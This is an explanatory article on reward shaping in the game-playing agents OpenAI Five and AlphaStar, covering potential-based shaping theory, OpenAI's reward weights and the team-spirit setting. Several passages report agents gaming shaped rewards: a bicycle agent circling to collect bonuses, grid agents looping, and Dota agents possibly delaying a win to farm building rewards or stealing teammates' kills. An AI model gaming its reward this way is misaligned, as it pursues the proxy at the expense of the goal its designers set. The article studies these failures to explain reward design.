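# Reward Shaping in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: Hand-Set Rewards and Rewards Drawn from Human Replays

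## Why game-playing agents were given extra rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A designer who uses reward shaping also rewards events along the way, usually because the reward for the task itself comes too rarely to learn from. Two of the best-known game-playing systems of the late 2010s used reward shaping. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, learned the team game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions two games to none in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II and reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, later that year.

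OpenAI and DeepMind both wanted agents that win, but they added other rewards because the games are long and the final result gives little information about any one move. OpenAI rewarded its agent for gold, kills, health and damaged buildings, with weights chosen by people who knew the game. DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar's main agents for following openings and unit choices taken from human games.

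### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes, guarded by towers, connect the bases. Creeps, weak soldiers that no player controls, walk down each lane in a steady stream and attack any enemy they meet. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the opposing base.

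Most of the play before an ancient is destroyed concerns resources. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep (a last hit) collects gold for it. A player can also finish off a dying creep on their own side (a deny), which keeps that gold from the opponent. Gold buys items, experience improves a hero's abilities, and a stronger hero gathers both faster, so small early leads tend to grow. Killing an enemy hero brings gold and removes that hero from the game for a while. None of this counts towards the result, so a team can lead in gold and kills for forty minutes and still lose the game when its ancient is destroyed.

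StarCraft II is usually played one against one, and each player runs a whole economy and army. Workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on buildings, more workers and fighting units. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different buildings and unit types, and most unit types are strong against some units and weak against others. Resources are so tight in the opening minutes that serious players memorize build orders, the sequences in which they make their first units and buildings. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, though the loser normally resigns first. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

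### One game as a learning problem

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game of Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. It typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero. An agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into a probability for each action. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million numbers that were adjusted during training.

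A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. Suppose the designers pay nothing until the ancient falls, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That is a sparse reward. The quantity the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. In one of OpenAI's experiments it was 0.9993. Multiplied by itself 20,000 times, 0.9993 becomes less than one millionth, so at the start of the game a win at the end is worth almost nothing. The designers can move γ closer to 1, but the return then depends on thousands more chance events.

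Most modern algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. With it, the algorithm can evaluate an action long before the game ends, making the action more probable if things turn out better than estimated. But the value function has to learn from the same rewards. OpenAI's system collected games in pieces of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and only the last of the eighty or so pieces contained the result. The result could influence the estimates for the opening only through a long chain of estimates in between.

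The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward and, in a team game, which players took them. A lost game may contain thousands of sound decisions and one disastrous fight, but a sparse reward gives the algorithm a single −1 for the whole game. Sound decisions do turn up more often in wins than in losses over enough games, but it can take a very large number of games for this pattern to emerge.

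These agents trained mostly through self-play, in which an agent plays against current and earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Self-play keeps the two sides roughly equal, so the agent both wins and loses and can learn something from the results, but it doesn't shorten the games.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding progress is the obvious remedy, but researchers had learned two decades before OpenAI Five that it can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It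 earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest, so circling kept adding to its total.

Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the fault with a numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point with each step. The designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so rocking back and forth earns 1 point per pair of steps. Without discounting, the bicycle can accumulate points this way without limit and earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. The fix is to subtract 3 points for every step back. The added rewards then cancel over any loop, and rocking loses 2 points per pair of steps, as it did under the original reward.

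### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state of the game a score, and on each step from a state s to the next state s′ adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when the score, or potential, rises and loses reward when it falls. The theorem guarantees that the best policies under the new reward are the same as under the old one for any potential, even a poorly chosen one.

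The proof rests on a sum that telescopes. Take a path of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over a path of T steps, the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the game never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. If the game does end, the designer makes that term zero by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Subtracting the same constant from every policy's return does not change how the policies rank.

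An example with three states illustrates this. The agent begins at Start and can move to Middle. From there it can return to Start or move to Goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 2 for Start, 5 for Middle and 0 for Goal. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for the step from Start to Middle, 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 for the step back, and 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 for the step from Middle to Goal. By comparison, a designer in Randløv and Alstrøm's position might give the same 2.5 for each step from Start to Middle but no penalties.

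| What the agent does | Return from the goal alone | With potential-based shaping | With the one-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to Goal | 9.00 | 7.00 | 11.50 |
| Turns back once, then goes to Goal | 7.29 | 5.29 | 11.82 |
| Moves between Start and Middle for ever | 0.00 | −2.00 | 13.16 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every return by exactly 2, the potential of Start, so going straight to Goal is still the best plan. The one-way bonus reverses the ranking of the plans, and the best one is then never to reach Goal.

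The theorem shows that under potential-based shaping, an agent cannot raise its total reward by looping. Single steps around a loop can still give large rewards, such as the 2.5 above, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game, but the designer has no guarantee of this. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and state that its guarantees do not apply.

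### What the guarantee requires

In games that end, such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the zero potential in final states matters because it keeps the shaping reward from favoring some ways of losing over others. Suppose a designer uses a team's gold lead as the potential and doesn't reset it to zero when the ancient is destroyed and the game ends. A team that loses with more gold then keeps more shaping reward, so the agent has a reason to collect gold in a lost game instead of gambling on a comeback. Setting the final potential to zero removes the remaining shaping reward on the last step. Time limits create a small exception because they can end an episode while the potential is not zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, stopped their training episodes after 324 steps, wherever the agent was, with γ at 0.99. The leftover term is then at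 most about 4% of the largest potential.

The shaping reward and the learning algorithm must also use the same γ. *SAT-MARL* (2020) describes a system that broke this rule, with γ at 1.0 in the shaping and 0.95 in most of the learning, and found little practical harm in one test of the difference. Perhaps more importantly, it notes that there was little guarantee to lose, because the deep-network algorithm had not been proven to reach the best policy even with matching values.

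The original theorem concerns agents that see the full state, which players of Dota 2 and StarCraft II don't. But the telescoping sum holds for every path through the game, whatever the agent could see, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the theorem to agents with a limited view.

The potential can change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if each step uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent reaches it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews attempts to go further, which have had mixed results. A 2015 method was meant to convert any extra reward into potential form, but in 2022 other researchers showed that the conversion can alter the best policy. They proposed reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

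Bonuses that follow no such scheme vary in risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus that the agent can earn only once, for reaching a milestone, from one that it can earn on every step. A one-time bonus may still make a worse route to the end look better. A bonus on every step is riskier in a game that ends, because the agent can earn more by prolonging the game than by finishing it.

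### More than one player

When there are several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the usual substitute for a single best policy is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that the theorem still holds in this setting, so a game keeps the same Nash equilibria if each player's shaping reward is built from a potential of its own. They also proved that a reward without the potential form changes the equilibria of some game. Devlin and Kudenko had published the first of these two results in 2011.

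The result covers potentials that depend on the state of the game, not rewards that depend on how well another player is doing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A designer may well want that, but the change creates a new game with a different equilibrium.

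Shaping can change what agents learn even when it leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, because a game can have several equilibria and shaping can steer training towards a better or a worse one. The literature that *SAT-MARL* draws on reports that shaping can either improve or worsen performance.

### Faster learning or a different goal

An extra reward can change how quickly an agent finds a good policy, and it can also change which policy is best. The 1999 theorem rules out a change in the best policy but does not cover how quickly the agent learns.

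A potential helps more the closer it matches the true value of each state. If it equals the value function of the best policy, every state's remaining value becomes zero, and the agent can choose the best action by looking only at the immediate shaped reward. Nobody has that potential for Dota 2, because having it would mean having solved the game. But people have a rough idea of it. They know that more gold is better than less and that a standing tower is better than a fallen one. Bahrpeyma recounts that Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple class of algorithms, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting the agent with the potential as its first guess at the value function. Shaping of this kind acts as prior knowledge that experience can later correct.

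Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how differently a potential can affect learning speed and safety. Their agent, which could see only a few cells around it, had to cross a nine-by-nine grid by finding the one gap in a line of lava. It learned with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five also used. They compared two potentials covered by the theorem, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. The shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

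The deaths occur because both potentials are negative everywhere except in final states, where they must be zero, so falling into the lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for a step into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The total shaping reward over a whole episode is the same however it ends, and dying is never the best policy, but an agent in its first hours of training hasn't learned this yet.

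They also tested a one-way bonus like the one in the bicycle example, and no agent learned the task in any of 20 runs. When a wall replaced the lava and agents had the smallest field of view, some agents with the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned the task either. The size of these effects won't transfer from toy worlds to a game like Dota 2. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee good results, since the looping agents failed with a reward that provably left the optimal policy unchanged.

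Theory alone therefore cannot settle what the added rewards did for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. That takes experiments, and the standard one is an ablation, in which researchers remove or change one component, retrain and compare the results. Training at this scale is expensive, and Berner and colleagues say they chose many details of their system without a full set of ablations.

Researchers compare agents by playing them against each other and turning the results into ratings. OpenAI used TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players online. On OpenAI's version of the scale, an agent that plays at random has a rating of 0, a hand-written program that beats beginners has about 105, and the version that beat the world champions has 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins roughly 80% of games. Training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so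 an ablation that changes the rating by less than that is very weak evidence of an effect.

DeepMind's team reported its ablations in Elo, the older rating system used in chess. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Both rating systems measure an agent relative to the opponents it has played, so a high rating against other programs does not necessarily mean the same strength against people.

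## OpenAI Five's reward table, 2018 to 2019

OpenAI published the weights in OpenAI Five's reward twice. The GitHub user dfarhi posted the first table in *Dota Reward Function* in mid-2018, when the system was beginning to beat amateur teams. The user name matches David Farhi, a member of OpenAI's Dota team. Berner and colleagues included the second table in an appendix to their 2019 paper, after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions. Most of the weights are the same in both tables.

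### The two tables

Towers in Dota 2 come in four tiers, from the outermost (tier one) to the pair beside the ancient (tier four). Two barracks stand behind each lane's tier-three tower, and a team that destroys them gets stronger creeps on that lane. A team that destroys all six barracks gets "mega creeps", which are even stronger. Shrines restore health. Mana is the energy that heroes spend on abilities. The courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Roshan is a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. Whoever kills it can pick up the Aegis, which revives its holder once.

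In the last column, "team" means every hero on the team receives the full amount, and "hero" means only the hero concerned does.

| Event | Mid-2018 | 2019 | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | 5 | Team |
| Ancient destroyed and game won | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 5 | Team |
| Tier-one tower | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| Tier-two tower | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | Team |
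| Tier-three tower | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 4.5 | Team |
| Tier-four tower | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| Shrine | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| Barracks | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | Team |
| Mega creeps unlocked | 4 | 4 | Team |
| Aegis gained | – | 5 | Team |
| Courier killed | – | −2 | Team |
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gold spent without the courier, per unit | – | 0.0006 | Hero |
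| Health, from zero to full | 2 | 2 | Hero |
| Mana, from zero to full | 0.75 | 0.75 | Hero |
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | Hero |
| Being outside the assigned lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second | Hero |

The building totals agree, although the two documents calculate them differently. In 2018, a standing building gave each hero on its own team a score of

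weight × (1 + 2 × fraction of health left).

A tier-one tower has a weight of 0.75, so it scores 2.25 at full health, 0.75 when it is about to fall and 0 afterwards. The 2019 paper uses the same rule but lists the total directly, with two thirds given gradually as the building loses health and one third when it falls. Winning is worth 10 points in both years. In 2018 these were split into 5 for the ancient's health, 2.5 for its destruction and a bonus of 2.5. The 2019 table combines the last two.

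The deny reward fell from 0.2 to 0.15, probably because the game changed. OpenAI adopted version 7.20 of Dota 2 in December 2018. In that version, players began to earn 20% of a creep's gold for denying it, according to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Version 7.20*. For a melee creep, that is 7 or 8 gold, worth about 0.045 in reward, which nearly makes up for the 0.05 cut.

The lane penalty may not have changed. During training, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalized it for leaving them. The penalty is 0.02 in the 2018 text, with no unit given, and 0.15 per second in the 2019 table. OpenAI calculated the 2018 rewards from one tick to the next, and OpenAI Five took 7.5 steps per second. If a tick here means one of those steps, the 2018 penalty also comes to 0.15 per second.

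The remaining differences are three additions. OpenAI's version of the game did not yet include Roshan in June 2018 (OpenAI, 2018), so an Aegis reward would have served no purpose in the first table. By 2019 the Aegis was worth 5 points to every hero, half as much as winning. OpenAI probably added the courier penalty because it had moved from several couriers to a single one in August 2018. A hand-written script controlled the courier, so the agent could protect it only indirectly. The third addition rewards a hero for spending gold without using the courier, at a tenth of the rate for earning gold.

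### What a last hit was worth

The tables differ most on the last hit, which is worth 0.16 in the 2018 table and −0.16 in the 2019 table. In both years a last hit also earned gold and experience, which the tables reward separately. Berner and colleagues justify the negative value by noting that the reward for gold and experience is already very high, and they put the total after the deduction at about 0.4.

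The game's gold and experience values allow a rough check. If 7 or 8 gold is 20% of a melee creep's value, a last hit on one gave 35 to 40 gold. The same calculation gives 45 to 55 gold for a ranged creep. The esports site Blix.gg, in a guide to a later version of the game, lists 57 experience for a melee creep and 90 for a ranged one. Siege creeps appear less often and give more gold, 59 to 72, along with 88 experience, according to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Siege Creep*, which also describes a later version. The table below uses the middle of each range.

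| Creep | Gold and experience alone | With −0.16 (2019) | With +0.16 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Ranged | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Siege | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

With the minus sign, only the siege creep gives a reward near 0.4. A melee creep, the most common kind, gives less than half that. Version 7.21, which OpenAI Five played against the world champions, cut the gold for melee creeps by another 3 on average, according to SteamDB. It also made the gold for ranged creeps grow faster during a game, so a ranged creep would have reached about 0.39 after two periodic upgrades.

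The figure of 0.4 fits the 2018 sign better if it counts only what the last hit itself adds. A hero near a dying enemy creep normally gets experience no matter who kills it, so the last hit adds only the gold and the explicit weight. For a melee creep, these total 0.39 with the 2018 sign and 0.07 with the 2019 sign.

So either 0.4 is a loose estimate or one of the documents has the wrong sign. Changing the sign from plus to minus would have cut the total reward for a melee last hit by almost two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Berner and colleagues' statement that they made only minor tweaks. A last hit increased the hero's reward under either sign, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

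### Why killing a hero has a negative weight

Both tables subtract 0.6 when a hero kills an enemy hero, even though kills are good in the game. A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the tables already reward. OpenAI's designers thought the combined reward was too high, so they used the negative weight to reduce it. According to dfarhi, the total reward for a kill is still positive.

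Suppose a hero alone kills a level-five enemy who has collected 2,000 experience. In version 7.20, a kill gives 40 experience plus 14% of the victim's own experience, divided among the killers, so this hero gains 320 experience, worth 0.64 in reward. According to the Dota 2 Wiki, the gold for a kill was 99 plus 7.2 per level of the victim until a later patch. The hero therefore gains 135 gold, worth 0.81 in reward. The negative weight for a kill lowers the total from 1.45 to 0.85. Even killing a level-one enemy with no experience gives a net reward of about 0.12.

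### The health function

A hero's health score does not rise in proportion to health. If x is the fraction of health left, the score is

h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2,

and the table multiplies any change in it by 2. At three levels of health the formula gives:

- x = 1: (1 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 1
- x = 0.5: (0.5 + 1 − 0.0625) / 2 ≈ 0.719
- x = 0.1: (0.1 + 1 − 0.6561) / 2 ≈ 0.222

A hero who drops from full health to half therefore loses 2 × (1 − 0.719) ≈ 0.56 points, and one who drops from half health to zero loses another 1.44. The last tenth of a hero's health is worth more than four times as much as the first tenth. dfarhi explains that the curve puts more weight on health when a hero is close to dying, which matches how people play. Damage that matters little to a healthy hero can decide whether a wounded one survives. Berner and colleagues say they set this function once and never tuned it.

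### From points to the training reward

OpenAI's system added up each hero's points at every step and then processed them in three stages.

OpenAI first subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, to keep the two teams from finding what it called positive-sum situations. In self-play, both teams learn from the same rewards, and without the subtraction they could both do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold for as long as possible. The subtraction cancels equal gains, so the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero.

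The subtraction also turns every reward for one team into a penalty for the other. When a tier-one tower falls, each attacker gains 2.25 points and each defender loses 2.25. As dfarhi points out, this gives a team a reason to defend its towers even though the table has no row for doing so. In the same way, killing the enemy's courier earns each hero 2 points, and when the game ends, each winner gains 10 points and each loser loses 10.

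In the second stage, the system mixed each hero's reward with its team's average reward. OpenAI changed the degree of mixing during training through a setting called team spirit, which the next section covers.

The third stage multiplied the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the game goes on:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the start. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and 0.216 after 30. Heroes become much stronger during a game, and late in the game they can kill many creeps at once, so most of the points come late. Berner and colleagues say that without a correction, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening.

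The two documents differ on whether this factor applies to the win reward. In the 2018 text, it multiplies all rewards, so a win at 30 minutes is worth 10 × 0.216 = 2.16. The 2019 paper exempts the win reward. If it exempts only the 5 points for the win itself, and the 5 for the ancient's health still shrink, the same win is worth 5 + 1.08 = 6.08.

This changes how much a win is worth relative to the other rewards. OpenAI's system divided all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation before learning from them, so only their relative size mattered. Under the 2018 rule, a win is worth about 4.4 tier-one towers throughout the game. Under the 2019 rule, its value rises from about 4.4 towers at the start to 12.5 after half an hour. Neither document says whether OpenAI changed the rule in between or only described it more precisely the second time.

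### One fight, scored

Suppose hero A meets enemy hero B alone, 10 minutes into the game. Both have full health, and B is at level five with 2,000 experience, like the victim above. A kills B, using 40% of its mana and losing half of its health, while B uses no mana. The other eight heroes do nothing that earns or loses points. The weights used in this example are the same in both tables.

| Hero A | Calculation | Points |
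|---|---|---|
| Health, from full to half | 2 × (0.719 − 1) | −0.56 |
| Mana, 40% spent | 0.75 × −0.4 | −0.30 |
| Gold | 135 × 0.006 | +0.81 |
| Experience | 320 × 0.002 | +0.64 |
| Kill | | −0.60 |
| Total | | −0.01 |

A won the fight, but its total reward is almost zero. B loses 2 points for health and 1 for dying, a total of −3. The gold that B drops on dying doesn't count, because the table has no penalty for losing gold.

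The next step subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each player's reward. B's team averages −3 / 5 = −0.6, so A and each of A's teammates gain 0.6. A's team averages almost zero, so the rewards on B's team hardly change. If team spirit stays at zero, the last step is to multiply every reward by 0.6, the factor for the 10-minute mark.

| | Own points | After subtracting the enemy average | After time weighting |
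|---|---|---|---|
| Hero A | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Each teammate of A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Hero B | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.80 |
| Each teammate of B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A's teammates, who took no part, receive slightly more than A does. But much of A's loss is temporary, because A gets back about 0.86 points, before time weighting, as its health and mana recover. A also keeps the 0.85 points for the kill, worked out above. If the rule for health also applies when B comes back to life, B recovers 2 of its 3 points, leaving a lasting penalty of 1 point for dying. The scoring therefore encourages A to protect its health in the short run but still rewards it for the kill in the long run.

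### Why the guarantee does not hold

The reward most resembles potential-based shaping in the 2018 description, where a hero's reward is the increase in its score from one tick to the next. Several parts of the reward break the guarantee of potential-based shaping, though Berner and colleagues do not explain why it fails.

The simplest is a missing γ. With the score as the potential Φ, a plain increase is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

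[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest amounts to a small reward at every step for having a high score. With γ at 0.9997, a value OpenAI used in 2018, staying at full health gives a hero the equivalent of 0.0006 per step, or 0.27 per minute. This affects which policy is best, though probably not much.

Gold is a clearer case. A hero gains reward when it earns gold but loses none when it spends the gold or loses it by dying. Suppose a hero loses 100 gold in a death and then earns 100 from creeps. It has as much gold as before the death, but it has gained 0.6 points of reward. A designer could fix this by using the total gold ever earned as the potential. Because that total never falls, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end of the game, which would take back all the gold reward in the last step. OpenAI's system took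 nothing back. The same is true for experience, which a hero never loses, and for towers and barracks.

Last hits, denies, kills and deaths are events that count each time they happen, so a hero that kills the same enemy five times gets the kill reward five times. The lane penalty depends on where a hero is, not on any change. Under the 2019 weight, a hero that leaves its lane for a minute loses 9 points and doesn't regain them by returning.

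The health and mana rewards come closest to the theorem's form, since they rise and fall with the state of the game, but time weighting keeps even these from meeting its conditions. If a hero heals from half health to full after 10 minutes, it gains 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.336 points. If it loses the same health again after 20 minutes, it loses only 0.56 × 0.36 = 0.202 points, so it returns to half health with a net gain of 0.134. Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem allows a potential that changes over time, but the weighting would have to apply to the score before the subtraction, and OpenAI applied it to the difference. In 2018 the weighting also changed the reward for winning, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged.

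Subtracting the enemy average, however, would not stop the terms from cancelling. If every hero's reward came from a potential, one hero's potential minus the average of the enemies' potentials would be another potential. The same is true of averaging across teammates.

Without the guarantee, winning as soon as possible may not earn the most reward. Suppose a team has reached the enemy ancient along one lane and could destroy it at once, while another lane is still untouched. The untouched lane's three towers and two barracks are worth 2.25 + 3 + 4.5 + 12 = 21.75 points per hero, more than twice the 10 for winning. If the team is sure to win anyway, it can destroy those buildings first and collect both rewards.

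If the detour takes five minutes, discounting with γ at 0.9997 halves the value of a reward received at the end, and the 2018 time weighting multiplies it by a further 0.77. Even if all the points arrived at the end, they would be worth 31.75 × 0.5 × 0.77, or about 12, against 10 for finishing immediately. The 2019 rule exempts the reward for winning from time weighting, which makes the detour less attractive late in the game. In a real game, the risk of losing the advantage is another reason to finish immediately.

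*Gym-μRTS* (2021) trained agents for a much simpler strategy game with the same kind of hand-made reward. It notes that in both systems, agents can collect more shaped reward through other good behaviour than by winning outright.

A debugging accident at OpenAI showed that the trained agent could get better at winning without earning more shaped reward. A team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made the agent stronger, with a win rate of about 55%, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the algorithm followed the shaped reward. They could not explain why zero in particular was a good value.

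### Who chose the weights

People on OpenAI's team who knew Dota 2 chose the weights at the start of the project. dfarhi called them "our local Dota experts" and said that the team had adjusted the weights only a handful of times by mid-2018. A year later, Berner and colleagues wrote that the team had built the reward function once, based on members' familiarity with the game, and made minor tweaks when the game changed. They found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. In 2018, OpenAI described most of the reward as the statistics that human players watch to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths and last hits.

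Neither document describes deriving the weights from data or searching systematically for better ones. Such a search would have needed a separate training run for each candidate table. Instead, the team changed the reward while the same agent continued training. The paper's list of major changes leaves out small improvements to the weights, so the 2019 table gives the final weights, and OpenAI Five learned some of its skill under slightly different ones.

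OpenAI reported in June 2018 that a bug had given heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. An agent trained with this and other bugs in the code had still beaten amateur teams. Few heroes reach level 25 before a game ends, so the error is weak evidence about how precise the more common rewards had to be.

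## Team spirit and the discount horizon in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's reward table hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, but two other settings changed how much its points were worth to the agent. Team spirit set how much the five heroes on a team shared their points, and the discount horizon set how far into the future points still counted. OpenAI raised both during training, which gave the heroes far more reason to help their teammates and prepare for a distant win.

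### How five heroes share their points

Let ρᵢ be the points that hero i has earned at one step, after the subtraction of the enemy average, and let ρ̄ be the average for its team. The hero's reward, before time weighting, is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, each hero keeps its own points. At 1, all five heroes receive the team average.

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3 the hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The last column of the table compares this with a team reward, which gives 1 point to every hero.

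| Team spirit τ | Hero who earned the point | Each teammate | Team reward of 1 point, relative to the hero's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 times |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.0 times |

The five heroes' shares of a 1-point solo reward always add up to 1, so team spirit moves points between teammates without creating any. All five heroes receive a 1-point team reward in full before averaging, so their average is also 1 and each hero gets 1 point whatever the value of τ. At τ = 1, a team reward therefore outweighs a solo reward of the same size by five to one, as Berner and colleagues point out in a note to their table.

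Raising τ makes towers more valuable relative to gold. A tier-one tower gives each hero 2.25 points, and a unit of gold gives 0.006 to the hero who collects it. To a hero, the tower is therefore worth as much as 375 gold it collects itself at τ = 0, and 1,875 at τ = 1.

Team spirit can also make a sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose a hero at full health dies so that its team can take a tier-one tower. The hero loses 2 points for health and 1 for dying. Ignoring the enemy's reward for the kill and the health that returns later, the hero's net reward is 2.25 − 3 = −0.75 points at τ = 0. At τ = 1, it bears only a fifth of its own loss, so its net reward is 2.25 − 0.6 = 1.65. The net reward becomes positive above a team spirit of about 0.31. Teammates also have a reason to prevent needless deaths when τ is above 0, since they share the loss, which reaches 0.6 points each at τ = 1.

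*OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018), an article for the news site Quartz, reports that the agents stole kills from each other at low team spirit. Much of the gold for a kill goes to the hero who lands the final blow, so at τ = 0 an agent gained by taking a kill that a teammate was about to make. Brooke Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, told Gershgorn that with higher team spirit the agents put more into team fights and into saving one another. The professional commentator Blitz, who had played against the June 2018 version, compared OpenAI Five to "five selfless players". OpenAI noted that the heroes' networks could not send each other messages. Their cooperation therefore had to come from what each network observed and what its training had rewarded.

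Team spirit solves a problem that the solo rewards create. Teammates in Dota 2 win or lose together, but they compete for gold, experience and kills once a designer rewards each hero for its own. If the only reward were for winning, all five heroes would receive the same reward, which would equal the team average, so the formula would change nothing at any τ.

### Why OpenAI started low

Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to play for the team and regarded τ = 1 as the real goal. They started training with a lower τ because they found that lower values reduced the variance of the learning signal early on. An untrained hero has to learn how to attack, retreat and use its abilities. If its reward also depends on what four other untrained heroes do, a good action often coincides with a bad reward, and the algorithm needs many more examples to tell that the action was good.

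A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Assume that the heroes' points vary independently and by equal amounts, and that an action affects only the points of the hero who takes it. Team spirit then shrinks the action's effect on that hero's reward to 1 − 0.8τ of its original size, and each teammate's points add noise with a weight of 0.2τ. Relative to τ = 0, the amount of data needed to detect the effect is

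1 + 4(0.2τ)² / (1 − 0.8τ)².

This comes to 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.11 at τ = 0.5, 1.79 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1. In this model, a little sharing barely raises the value, and most of the increase occurs close to full sharing.

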